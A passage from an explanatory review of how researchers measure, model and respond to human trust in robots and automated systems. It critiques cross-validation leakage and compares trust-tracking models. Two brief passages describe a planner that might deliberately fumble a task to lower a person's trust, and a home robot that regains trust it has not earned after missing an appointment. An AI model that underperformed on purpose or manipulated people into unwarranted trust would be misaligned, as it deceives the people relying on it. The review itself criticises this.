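Researchers also disagree about whether a low score means distrust. Some think distrust is the bottom of the trust scale, while others think it is a separate dimension, so that a person can be low on both. Someone who has just got into a hired car, for example, may have no trust in its steering yet, but no suspicion of it either. Walker and colleagues explain why some of the evidence for two dimensions may be misleading. When researchers group statements that people answer alike, the negatively worded ones often form their own group, but this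 may only reflect how people respond to positive and negative wording. A driver who agrees that her car is dependable and also that it is deceptive may tend to agree with whatever she reads. The idea of two dimensions failed an empirical test in work by Alarcon and colleagues, though they studied people's general propensity to trust, not their trust in a particular system.

The dispute affects what a program learns. *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (Green and Iqbal, 2025) used a five-point scale for Muir's questions, from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". A newcomer with no opinion of a robot would probably choose the middle of the first scale, but might choose a point near the bottom of the second. If suspicion has its own bodily signs, the lowest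 labels on the second scale would mix suspicious people with people who don't know the robot yet.

Labels can also come from what people do, but these don't always agree with what people report. Love and colleagues describe evidence of both agreement and disagreement. In research on detecting manufacturing faults with a machine's help, reported trust and behaviour were closely related. Wiegmann and colleagues, however, found that people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it, and questioned whether reported trust and trusting behaviour are the same thing. Part of that mismatch may come from asking people about reliability, because trust is broader than a belief about performance. Schmitt and colleagues' "trust reliance paradox" is harder to explain this way. Psychologists have found similar gaps between questionnaires and behaviour in research on self-control,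 so trust questionnaires may not be unusually bad.

Love and colleagues prefer to measure behaviour because a radiographer's diagnosis affects the patient, while her opinion of the software may not. This is persuasive if the aim is to prevent accidents. But reliance depends on workload and time pressure as well as trust, so a program trained on people's choices will learn the effects of these too. A program trained on ratings might predict little of what people do, even if it reproduced the ratings perfectly.

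### Thousands of windows from 120 ratings

Green and Iqbal's best program predicted trust ratings with 97.5% accuracy. Their 30 participants watched a robot arm build toy sandwiches out of blocks, one in each of four tasks lasting about four minutes. They had to report any errors while also completing word searches, so looking at the robot took time away from the puzzles. They believed that $5 of their $15 payment depended on how well they and the robot did. The robot made no errors for half of the participants, but for the other half it put an ingredient into a storage bin instead of the sandwich in the third and fourth tasks. Everyone rated their trust after each task.

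A wristband with leads to two fingers measured skin conductance, skin temperature and blood volume pulse, which rises and falls with each heartbeat. Glasses recorded where participants looked, and a camera recorded 17 facial movements. Participants sat still for four minutes before the first task. The researchers subtracted each person's average skin and pulse readings during this rest from their later readings. This removes some of the differences between people, but not differences in how their readings change once they start work.

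Each window lasted 30 seconds, and a new one started every 10 seconds. A four-minute task therefore gives

$$\frac{240-30}{10}+1=22\ \text{windows}$$

Thirty people each did four tasks, which gave about 2,640 windows but only 120 ratings. Each rating was the label for all 22 windows from its task.

The researchers compared six learning methods using *ten-fold cross-validation*. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The table shows the accuracy of three of the methods. A *decision tree* sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether skin temperature is more than one degree above its resting level. *Extra Trees* combines the predictions of many partly randomised trees. *Logistic regression* is a linear method, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

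| Signals | Extra Trees | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood volume pulse | 52.6% | 46.2% | 55.1% |
| Skin temperature | 64.1% | 62.8% | 52.6% |
| Skin conductance | 67.9% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| Gaze | 72.8% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| Skin conductance and temperature | 92.5% | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| All four of these signals | 97.5% | 90.0% | 57.2% |
| All four and facial movements | 75.0% | 86.8% | 57.5% |

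The models' accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the most common rating, rather than with the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five ratings. Green and Iqbal say that some ratings were more common than others, but not how common the most frequent one was. Their results for blood volume pulse suggest that it may have made up about 55% of the ratings. Given this signal alone, three quite different methods all scored between 55.0% and 55.3%, as one would expect if each had learned little more than to give the most common rating every time. If so, logistic regression with all four signals was hardly better than always guessing that rating.

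### Recognising the session instead of the trust

Green and Iqbal do not say whether they kept each person's windows together when they divided the data into ten parts. If they assigned windows to the parts at random, as Akash and colleagues did with their brain recordings, almost every test window overlapped a training window by 20 of its 30 seconds. On average, the training data would contain about 19 of the other 21 windows from the same task, all with the same label as the test window.

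A program tested in this way can predict the right label without having learned anything about trust. It can find the training windows most like the test window, which probably come from the same person doing the same task, and copy their label. For people who gave the same rating after every task, recognising the person would be enough. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* notes that programs trained on data from wearables and phones can often identify the individual who produced the data.

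The results for skin conductance and temperature fit this explanation. Both have a level that changes slowly, so windows from the same task will tend to have similar values. Suppose a program can distinguish 20 levels of each. With temperature alone, the 120 tasks would be spread over 20 levels, an average of six per level, and the program would often confuse them. Together, the two signals give 400 combinations, more than three per task, so they can identify a task much more precisely. Extra Trees scored 64.1% and 67.9% with the two signals separately and 92.5% with both.

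The difference between the methods is also consistent with memorisation. A tree can memorise individual tasks because it can label one small range of temperature and conductance 2 and the range next to it 5. A linear method can learn a general tendency, for example that people sweat more when they trust the robot less, but it has too few weights to memorise 120 tasks. The two linear methods never scored above 63.2%, whatever signals they used.

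However, this doesn't prove that the trees recognised tasks. Trust may affect the signals in ways that a weighted sum can't capture. The robot and the puzzle occupied different parts of the participant's view, so a look at the robot corresponds to a region of gaze positions, which trees can represent more easily than linear methods can. People may also show distrust in opposite ways. A support vector machine reached 82.1%, between the tree-based and linear methods.

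The timing of the ratings is another reason for doubt. In the third task, the robot made its first error at the fourth of the sandwich's five layers, but participants gave their rating at the end, so windows from before the error are labelled with a rating given after it. Suppose the error came halfway through the task and lowered the ratings of all 15 people who saw it. Ten windows per person, 150 in all, or 5.7% of all windows, would lie wholly before the error. A program that followed trust from moment to moment would get these "wrong", because the participants still trusted the robot at that point, so its accuracy could not exceed about 94%. That limit would be higher if the error came earlier or if fewer people changed their ratings, but such a program could reach 97.5% only if trust hardly changed during a task.

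Adding facial movements lowered the accuracy of Extra Trees by 22.5 percentage points. Green and Iqbal suggest that the camera data were noisy because participants spent long periods looking down at their puzzles, and that 17 facial measurements may have been too many. The single decision tree lost only 3.2 points, which supports the second suggestion. A single tree usually tests every feature at each step, so it can leave out the useless ones. Extra Trees usually tests a random selection, most of which would have been facial movements because the camera supplied 17 measurements and the other sensors only five. The drop may therefore reflect how the method works, and it is weak evidence that faces reveal little about trust.

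### How much accuracy drops with new people

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with a hypothetical test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this example, since one patient walks faster than one healthy person. But if each person provides ten recordings and the researchers divide the recordings at random between training and testing, the program will be right every time, because each speed identifies a person whose diagnosis it has already seen. If the researchers instead test it on a person it has never seen, it will be right about half the time.

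The researchers then measured the effect with real data from 30 people who carried a phone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and climbed stairs. A program used the phone's motion sensors to recognise each activity. Its error rate was 2% when the researchers divided the recordings at random into training and test data, and between 7% and 9% when they tested it on people who were not in the training data.

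A simulation shows when the difference is greatest. Saeb and colleagues built each artificial sensor reading from four parts:

$$\text{reading}=aD+bP+cV+dE$$

Here $D$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, $P$ is specific to each person and stays the same in all their recordings, $V$ varies from one recording to the next, and $E$ is variation in the feature itself. The constants $a$ to $d$ set the strength of each term. With only a few people, increasing the differences between them by raising $b$ made the program much worse at diagnosing new people, but a test that divided recordings at random did not show this. The researchers also measured each program's true error rate on ten new simulated people. Tests that kept all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set came close to this rate, while random division greatly underestimated it. The gap narrowed as the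 number of people grew, because each person became harder to identify. The problem is likely to be serious in studies of trust, which often have 30 participants or fewer.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. Of these, 28 (45%) had divided the data by recording. Their median error rate was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in papers that divided it by person. The papers studied different conditions, so the way they divided the data may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often, even though the results from papers that divided the data by recording were more doubtful.

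The closest comparison to Green and Iqbal's experiment comes from research on stress. Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring*, tested the same programs on the same data with different divisions. On two collections of heart and skin data, methods based on many trees scored 96 to 100 out of 100 when the same people appeared in both training and testing. They lost between 28 and 59 points when tested on new people. (The score gives each type of stress equal weight, however common it is.)

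A third dataset came from drivers who wore the same model of wristband as Green and Iqbal's participants. All the programs performed at about chance when tested on new people, but the tree-based methods scored 90 to 98 when near copies of the training data were allowed into the test data. This result exaggerates what would happen in an ordinary study, because the researchers deliberately added two slightly altered copies of every window. The data also differed between the two tests, because the researchers adjusted the readings for each person's usual level only when testing on new people. Still, the result shows that tree-based methods can score over 90 on signals from which they have learned nothing useful about new people.

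Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas also cite an earlier test by the researchers who collected one of these datasets. Accuracy fell from 90.0% when the data were split at random to 58.9% when the program was tested on a person whose data were not used in training. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 61.8% of the time.

We don't know how accurate Green and Iqbal's program would be with new people, and the 97.5% can't be taken as an estimate. The program might well recognise trust better than chance, since their participants had good reason to watch an unreliable robot more.

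### Rating every step, or predicting one decision

Guo and colleagues collected labels much more often. Their 30 participants took turns with a robot to stack ten blocks, using a keyboard to control its arm on their turns. They did this three times, seeing the blocks directly in the easiest task, only through cameras in the second, and through upside-down camera pictures in the hardest. Participants answered Muir's questions after each block, which gives up to 900 sets of answers, compared with Green and Iqbal's 120.

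The program used heart, skin and shoulder-muscle signals together with a measure of how well the building work was going. If the centre of a block on layer $l$ is a distance $x$ to one side of its support, its skew $S$ is $xl$, or zero on the bottom layer. The risk that the structure will collapse after block $n$ is

$$F_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}0.8^{\,n-k}S_k$$

A block one centimetre out of place on the third layer adds 3 to the risk. After two more perfectly placed blocks, the misplaced block still contributes 1.92. The program received the risk values for all the blocks placed so far and used them to determine which parts of the bodily signals to give more weight.

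With trust divided into three levels, the program was right 81.1% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% with the bodily signals alone and 73.1% with the building measure alone. With seven levels, accuracy was 74.3%, and many of the wrong answers were close to the correct level. For example, when people reported the highest level of trust, the program predicted the level just below it 39% of the time.

Guo and colleagues do not describe how they divided the data into training and test sets. All the windows between one block and the next have the same building history and the same label, and two structures are unlikely to have exactly the same history. If the researchers had assigned windows to the two sets at random, a program could have matched the histories and been right almost every time using the building measure alone. The accuracy of 73.1% suggests either that they did not split such windows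 between training and testing or that the program did not learn to match the histories.

Participants reported the least trust in the robot in the easiest task and the most in the hardest, and their mental workload followed the same order, so the program may have been detecting effort rather than trust. This pattern contradicts the usual argument for bodily signals. Participants may have trusted the robot more in the hardest task because they were glad that it could place blocks without having to interpret an upside-down picture. A program that learned this pattern and then monitored a driver straining to see through fog might give a higher estimate of her trust in the car.

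In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, Shamszare and Choudhury (2025) used a decision as the label instead of a rating. Sixty people used an app for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which showed them recommendations from an AI system and a human. The label was whose recommendation they trusted, with 40 cases for the AI and 20 for the human. The program had to predict this from the face and skin conductance, recorded either between six and three seconds before the decision or in the last three seconds. Each person seems to have contributed one decision, so the program could not succeed by recognising someone from the training data.

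The test included only 12 decisions, eight in favour of the AI and four in favour of the human, so a model that always answered "AI" would have got eight right.

| Decisions predicted correctly, out of 12 | Six to three seconds before | Last three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "AI" | 8 | 8 |
| Face | 10 | 7 |
| Skin conductance | 9 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 9 |

Shamszare and Choudhury compared their programs with a dummy program that scored 33% by always answering "human". The face program got two more decisions right than the better constant guess in the earlier period, and one fewer in the later period. A program with a true accuracy of two thirds would get at least 10 out of 12 right by luck about 18% of the time. A score of 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to 95%.

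The app study concludes that faces predict trust better than skin conductance does, while Green and Iqbal got worse results when they added faces. Both comparisons are too weak for this disagreement to need explaining. In the app study, faces were ahead by one decision in the earlier period, and skin conductance was ahead by one in the later period. In Green and Iqbal's experiment, a random division of the data would have favoured slowly changing signals such as skin conductance over facial movements that come and go. If the disagreement is real, differences between the experiments could explain it. People reading advice on a screen are easier to film than people bent over a word search, and the app study described faces in much more detail.

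The app study's label is also narrower than a trust rating. Someone who trusts neither adviser may still have to choose one, and someone who trusts both may choose the AI because its advice matches what she already thought. The program predicts which recommendation people will prefer, not how much they trust the AI or whether that trust is justified.

### What a convincing test would need

Researchers should divide the data according to who will use the program. A robot that guides visitors around a hospital mostly encounters strangers, so its program needs testing on people who were not in the training data. A car can learn its owner's behaviour over weeks, so researchers can reasonably train its program on her earlier trips and test it on later ones. Saeb and colleagues make the same distinction between diagnosing new patients and following known ones. In either case, windows of data from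 the same few minutes should not appear in both training and testing.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a published exchange about Saeb's paper, Max Little recommends running the test with both divisions of the data and investigating any large difference between the results. Gaël Varoquaux adds that researchers should hold out 10% to 20% of the data at a time, because testing on a single person gives a very unstable result. Green and Iqbal could follow this advice without collecting more data.

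Little also warns that testing a program on new people doesn't rule out other misleading patterns. If all the healthy people in a medical study are young, a program can learn to recognise age instead of illness and still do well on new people from the same study. In Green and Iqbal's experiment, the robot's errors always came in the last two tasks. If skin temperature tends to rise as people sit and work, a program could learn that warm fingers mean low trust, and it would still do well on new participants who saw the robot fail at the same point. The researchers would need to vary when the errors occur.

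Workload needs similar treatment. Varoquaux describes a study by Liem and colleagues that estimated brain age from scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which changes the images, so the researchers also tested their program on a group chosen to make age and movement unrelated. Guo and colleagues' program would be more convincing if it could distinguish high from low trust among people doing the same stacking task, where the difficulty is the same for everyone.

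The number of participants is more important than the number of windows. If a program is right with probability $p$ and researchers test it on $n$ independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 22 windows that share a rating are not independent cases, and counting them as if they were understates the margin of error. For an accuracy of 80%, the margin would be 1.5 percentage points if all 2,640 windows were independent. It is about 7 points if each of the 120 ratings counts as one case, and about 14 if each of the 30 people does. The true margin in an experiment like Green and Iqbal's probably lies between 7 and 14 points, because the four ratings from one person are related but not identical.

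If a program's output will trigger an action, its stated confidence also has to match its accuracy. Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas found that the usual way of adjusting a program's confidence fails if the adjustment uses people from the training data. In one case, stated confidence and accuracy with new people differed by an average of 25.6 percentage points. Using people outside the training data for the adjustment reduced the difference to 5.4 points. Without this change, a car that warned its driver whenever the estimated probability of overtrust reached 90% would give many more false warnings than its designers expected.

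Finally, the signals have to improve on predictions made from the machine's own record. After a robot drops an ingredient in the wrong bin, we can guess without sensors that the person watching trusts it less. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a program using the record of the building work alone was right 73.1% of the time, only eight points less than the full program, which also used sensors on the chest, skin and shoulders. A fair test would measure how much better the sensors predict the trust of someone outside the training data than a simple program given the machine's successes and failures and the time since the person started.

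## Tracking trust over time and adapting the system to it

Most of the programs in these experiments estimate trust separately for each window of a few seconds or minutes of recordings, but a driver's trust carries over from one window to the next. If she has read her phone calmly for 20 minutes and then looks up for five seconds because of a siren, such a program might estimate that her trust in the steering collapsed and then recovered, when it probably didn't.

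To avoid this, the program needs a model of how trust changes, including how much carries over from one moment to the next and what makes it rise or fall. Lee and Moray's equation for the juice plant was an early example. A later one by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, makes trust $T$ move a fixed fraction $s$ of the way towards what the operator currently believes about the machine's capability, $B$:

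$$T(n)=(1-s)\,T(n-1)+s\,B(n)+\epsilon(n)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random variation. If $s$ is 0.1 and an operator whose trust is 80 comes to believe that the machine's capability is only 50, her trust will fall to 77 after one step and about 60 after ten. Gao and Lee model self-confidence the same way, and the difference between trust and self-confidence gives the operator's preference for automatic control.

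A model of how trust changes can't track each person's trust accurately on its own, because people differ. A driver who loses little trust after failures will trust her car more than the model predicts, and the estimate will stay too low unless a behavioural signal or a trust rating corrects it.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use no bodily signals at all. They predict trust from the machine's record and an occasional rating. Trust lies between 0 and 1, and they represent it with a *Beta distribution*, a curve that gives the probability of each value and whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The prediction is the mean of the curve:

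$$\text{predicted trust}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount to $a$, and each failure adds a fixed amount to $b$. For most people, the amount added for a failure is larger. Suppose a driver starts with $a=6$ and $b=4$, so her predicted trust is 0.60. Five successes worth 1 each raise it to 11/15, or 0.73. One failure worth 3 then lowers it to 11/18, or 0.61, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

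Because $a$ and $b$ can only grow, each new event matters less than the one before. After 50 successes instead of five, the same failure would lower the driver's trust only from 0.93 to 0.89. When trust is low, a success can have a larger effect than a failure. If someone starts with $a=2$ and $b=18$, her trust is 0.10, and a failure lowers it only to 0.09, while a success raises it to 0.14.

If the machine succeeds with probability $r$, a success is worth $w_s$ and a failure $w_f$, trust eventually settles at

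$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, the driver's trust in a car that succeeds 90% of the time would settle at 0.75 over many trips. It would settle at 0.90 only if successes and failures had equal weight. Her extra caution may still be sensible if a failure harms her much more than a success helps her.

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. They could see only one task's display at a time, and an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them check the pictures. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model learned typical values of $a$, $b$ and the two weights from the other 38 people. It then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and one further rating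 every ten trials.

The root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.059 when the program received a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials. A version of Lee and Moray's equation had an error of 0.101. Guo and Yang don't report the error from predicting that each person would repeat their latest rating. Most people's ratings settled after the first trials, so that prediction might have been hard to improve on.

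The model also fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low. They used two measures to sort people, one of which was the model's error, so the label "oscillator" partly reflects the model's failure to predict a person's trust.

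Because the model only adds up successes and failures, their order doesn't affect its final prediction. This makes it slow to respond when a machine's reliability changes. If the harbour operator has seen 1,000 correct identifications by day and then ten wrong ones in a row in fog, the model with the same weights predicts that her trust will fall only from 0.996 to 0.967. Guo and Yang say they assume that reliability is constant and that people learn at once whether each task succeeded. In Gao and Lee's equation, trust moves at the same speed however long the history, so it can follow a change in reliability, but the effect of a failure soon fades.

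Neither model includes what people tell each other about a machine. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of inference to teams of several people and several robots, where trust can spread from one person to another.

### Learning from interventions

Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (*OPTIMo*), introduced in 2015, also predicts trust from a robot's performance, but then corrects the prediction using the supervisor's actions. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) explains the model in detail. The robot was a simulated drone that followed coastlines, roads and forest paths by itself, and the supervisor could take over the steering whenever it strayed.

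The program divides time into windows of a few seconds and keeps a histogram of how probable each level of trust is. In each window, it takes these steps:

1. It shifts the histogram up or down according to the drone's latest performance and whether that performance has improved or worsened. It also spreads the histogram out, since trust may have changed for unknown reasons.
2. It checks whether the supervisor took over. It multiplies the probability of each trust level by the chance that she would have done what she did at that level.
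3. If she pressed a button to report that her trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, or gave a full rating, it multiplies by the chance of that report too.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and carries the result into the next window.

Suppose the program estimates a 20% probability that the supervisor's trust is low, 50% that it is medium and 30% that it is high. Suppose also that she would take over in 60% of windows when her trust is low, 30% when it is medium and 10% when it is high. If she takes over, the program multiplies each probability by the takeover rate for that level, which gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, so the probability of high trust has fallen from 30% to 10%.

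But if she has just received an instruction to follow a different road, she has to take over whatever she thinks of the drone. Her chance of doing so might be 90% at every level of trust, and multiplying every level's probability by the same number changes nothing after rescaling. This is why the program includes such changes of target. It therefore handles one of the cases in which a person's actions don't reflect her trust, provided that someone has entered the outside cause. It would still count a takeover made out of curiosity or boredom as a sign of distrust.

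Before building the model, Xu collected ratings and interventions from 21 people over about ten sessions each. The test statistics imply that differences between people accounted for about 65% of the variation in trust, the share of time they spent steering for about 27%, and the drone's own record of its failures for little more than 1%. The large differences between people are a good reason to fit the model separately to each user, as OPTIMo does. The low figure for recorded failures suggests that the record missed much of what bothered people. The software counted a failure only when it could not produce a steering command, so following the wrong path would not have counted.

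The participants flew every route twice. Their trust ratings differed between the two flights, but how often they intervened did not reliably change. Interventions may therefore be more useful for distinguishing people or sessions than for tracking slow changes in one person's trust. People pressed the "trust gained" or "trust lost" buttons by accident when the program prompted them, so Xu added a term for mistaken presses.

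Xu reports that OPTIMo predicted ratings more accurately than several existing methods. Guo and Yang found that OPTIMo's error was 0.139, nearly twice that of their own model. However, they tested it without the interventions, one of its main sources of evidence, so that all the models would use the same data.

### A Kalman filter for drivers

In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues applied the same cycle of prediction and correction to drivers using a *Kalman filter*, which engineers use for tasks such as tracking an aircraft's position from noisy radar readings. The filter keeps a single best estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, instead of a histogram.

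Their simulated Level 3 car steered itself but could not get round abandoned vehicles, so it had to warn the driver to take over. Sometimes it gave a false alarm, and sometimes it missed an obstacle. In the prediction step, trust after event $k$ depends on trust before it and on what kind of event occurred:

$$T_{k+1}=\alpha T_k+\beta_1L_k+\beta_2F_k+\beta_3M_k+u_k$$

$L$ is 1 for a correct warning, $F$ is 1 for a false alarm, and $M$ is 1 for a miss; each is 0 otherwise. $u$ is random variation. The correction step uses three observations from the time between events: the share of time the driver looked at another task, the share of time she left the automation on, and her score on the other task, which was to find a letter Q among many Os.

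With only one observation, already converted to the trust scale, the correction is simple. Let $T^-$ be the predicted trust and $P$ its variance, and let $z$ be the trust that the observation indicates and $R$ the variance of that reading. The new estimate is

$$\hat T=T^-+K(z-T^-),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

Suppose a driver's estimated trust is 60 when a false alarm occurs. False alarms usually lower trust by 5 points, so the predicted trust is 55. She then spends so long looking for Qs that her gaze indicates a trust of 75. If $P$ is 100 and $R$ is 300, $K$ is 0.25 and the estimate moves a quarter of the way from 55 to 75, which is 60. A more reliable gaze measure, with an $R$ of 100, would move it to 65. A brief glance at a siren therefore changes the estimate only slightly, but the estimate keeps changing if the driver goes on watching the road.

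Eighty people each drove twice, with 12 events per drive. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the model to data from 76 of the drivers and tested it on the other four. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's typical error was below 10 points for one driver and below 20 for the other three.

Those errors are large compared with how much the drivers' trust moved. Drivers filled in a trust questionnaire only at the end of each drive. After each event, they chose one of five answers, from a significant decrease in trust to a significant increase. The researchers worked backwards from the questionnaire score, counting each step up or down as 3 points, a value they chose themselves. If the system errs at the second, third, fifth and eighth of twelve events, as in the experiment, and a driver reports one step down after each error and one step up after each correct warning, her trust score stays within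 a range of 15 points. An estimation error close to 20 would exceed that whole range, so a constant guess near the middle of it would do better.

The observations also depend on more than trust. A driver has to take the wheel to pass a real obstacle but not after a false alarm, so her use of the automation would differ between the two cases even if her trust didn't. The model, however, assumes that events affect these observations only through trust.

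It can be hard to say whether a trust estimate is wrong. After a false alarm, one test driver reported less trust but then looked at the other task more, used the automation more and scored more points, and the filter raised its estimate. Judged against the driver's reported trust, the estimate was wrong, but it was a better indication than the rating of whether the driver was watching the road.

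*Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* (2025) estimates trust from driving behaviour during separate traffic events. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) instead proposes a set-based estimator for Level 3 cars. This kind of estimator rules out values that are no longer possible, without estimating which of the remaining values is most likely.

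For example, suppose a driver's trust lies between 50 and 70, and a false alarm can lower it by 0 to 15 points. After a false alarm, her trust lies between 35 and 70. If she leaves the automation on, and the model assumes that nobody does so with trust below 45, the range narrows to between 45 and 70. A car that should act only when trust is certain to be above 60 would do nothing. A range suits a safety system better than a precise figure that may be wrong, but it is reliable only if the assumptions behind its limits are correct. If some drivers leave the automation on with trust of 40, the estimator will rule out their true level of trust.

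The set-based approach can also track trust and perceived risk separately. That would help distinguish a driver who grabs the wheel because she has lost trust from one who is only worried about the road.

### Planning around a person's trust

*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) distinguishes research that infers trust from research that uses the estimate to guide what a robot does. Chen and colleagues did both in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). Their robot cleared plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table while a person watched, and the person could step in to move an object instead.

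The robot plans its actions with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a method for choosing a series of actions when some relevant information is hidden. The robot can observe which objects remain on the table but not how much the person trusts it, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust on a seven-point scale. It updates those probabilities when the person steps in or holds back. It also has a model, learned from data, of how its actions change trust. It chooses the action with the best expected result over the whole task, taking into account the effect on trust as well as the immediate gain.

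In a sample run, the robot moved the plastic bottles first and the wine glass last, once its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. A robot that considered only the next step began with the glass, and the person, who did not yet trust it, stepped in. If she would let the robot move the glass 30% of the time at first and 80% of the time after seeing it move the bottles, starting with the bottles makes the robot far more likely to be able to finish the job. It also adds no work, because the bottles have to be moved anyway. Chen and colleagues tested the method with 201 people online and 20 people with a real robot.

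The planner optimizes the team's result, so it would not always raise the person's trust. If the robot often broke glasses, the best plan might even be for it to fumble a plastic bottle on purpose, lowering the person's trust so that she moved the glass herself.

When estimated trust falls, Xu's "trust-seeking" robots drive or fly more conservatively, and Xu reports gains in efficiency in controlled experiments and field trials. Akash and colleagues, who had earlier tried to recognise trust from EEG and skin conductance, later had a system adjust how much it explained based on the person's estimated trust and workload. More explanation may help someone who doubts a good recommendation, but it also gives a busy person more to read. Explanations are a risky way to adjust trust, though, because in the earlier experiments on advice they did not make people better at noticing wrong recommendations.

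### Warning people who rely when they shouldn't

Okamura and Yamada wanted to correct people's reliance without estimating their level of trust. In their drone experiment, people tended to keep using the automatic pothole inspection after a storm cut its accuracy from 90% to 50%. The researchers tested whether a well-timed warning would change that.

Their rule compares the system's chance of success, $P_{\text{auto}}$, with the person's chance of success, $P_{\text{man}}$. It also involves two things that nobody can observe, the person's estimate of the system's chance, $P_{\text{trust}}$, and her estimate of her own, $\hat P_{\text{man}}$. She is overtrusting if

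$$P_{\text{trust}}>\hat P_{\text{man}}\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{man}}>P_{\text{auto}}$$

and undertrusting if both inequalities point the other way. The program infers the first inequality from her choice, so it needs only the second. At each checkpoint, it flags a choice of automatic inspection that the second inequality makes a mistake. If it has also flagged at least one of the previous two choices, it shows a warning. This avoids bothering people about a single lapse.

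Four groups received different warnings just after clicking the button for automatic inspection. One saw a red warning triangle, another heard a falling tone, a third read "This choice might not be a good idea", and the fourth saw a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. A fifth group received no warning. The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy if manual inspections were right 86% of the time and automatic ones 50%.

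| Warning | People | Inspected by hand before the storm | Inspected by hand during the storm | Accuracy during the storm | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% | 58% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% | 63% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% | 65% |
| Words | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% | 63% |

All four warned groups inspected more pictures by hand once the storm began, but only the group given a written warning inspected significantly more than the unwarned group. That group was also significantly better than the unwarned group at telling damaged road from sound road during the storm, although every group did worse at this than before the storm. Okamura and Yamada found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The close match between the last two columns suggests that the warnings worked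 simply by moving inspections from the drone to the person. If so, the warned groups' higher accuracy is probably real, but the groups were too small to establish it.

The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants. The researchers say the other 78 steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time. Manual inspection took longer, so people who obeyed a warning could have been more likely to miss the time limit, which would affect the comparison between groups.

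The experiment doesn't show that anyone's trust changed. Telling people that a choice is a bad idea is close to giving an instruction, and they may have complied without changing their opinion of the drone. If they had learned that its vision is poor in storms, they should have gone back to automatic inspection when the sky cleared and stopped using it in the next storm without being warned, but the experiment ended during the first storm. This may not matter for the road inspection, as long as the system keeps giving warnings.

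The method requires knowing whether the system or the person is better at the task in the present conditions, but it doesn't require a camera on the face or electrodes. In the experiment, the researchers set the drone's accuracy and chose pictures they expected people to judge correctly more than 75% of the time. They suggest that a real system could calculate its own accuracy from its sensors and algorithms, and estimate the person's from trial runs.

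A wrong estimate of the system's own accuracy can do more harm than giving no warning at all. Suppose fog has cut the drone's accuracy to 50%, but the drone still calculates 90%. It would not warn people who relied on it. If it also used the rule for undertrust, it would warn people who had sensibly started to inspect the road themselves that they trusted it too little.

People may also have good reasons to accept lower accuracy. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying $P_{\text{man}}$ by a factor $\gamma$ for the person's willingness to do the task by hand. During the storm, a factor of 0.6 would reduce the person's 86% to 52%, just above the drone's 50%, so choosing the drone would still count as overtrust. A factor of 0.5 would reduce it to 43%, and the same choice would count as correct. Whoever sets $\gamma$ therefore decides how much accuracy a person may give up to save time.

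### Raising trust without deserving it

A system that can estimate and influence trust could also raise trust it hasn't earned. Guo and Yang describe a household robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment but has missed a change of date. They write that after many such experiences, the person will probably trust the robot more accurately and may stop following its reminders blindly. They also suggest that a home robot that detects an unexpected drop in its owner's trust could use recovery strategies to regain it. They don't present this as a problem, but if the drop followed a missed appointment, the owner would be right to start checking the calendar, and a robot that persuaded her not to would make her worse off.

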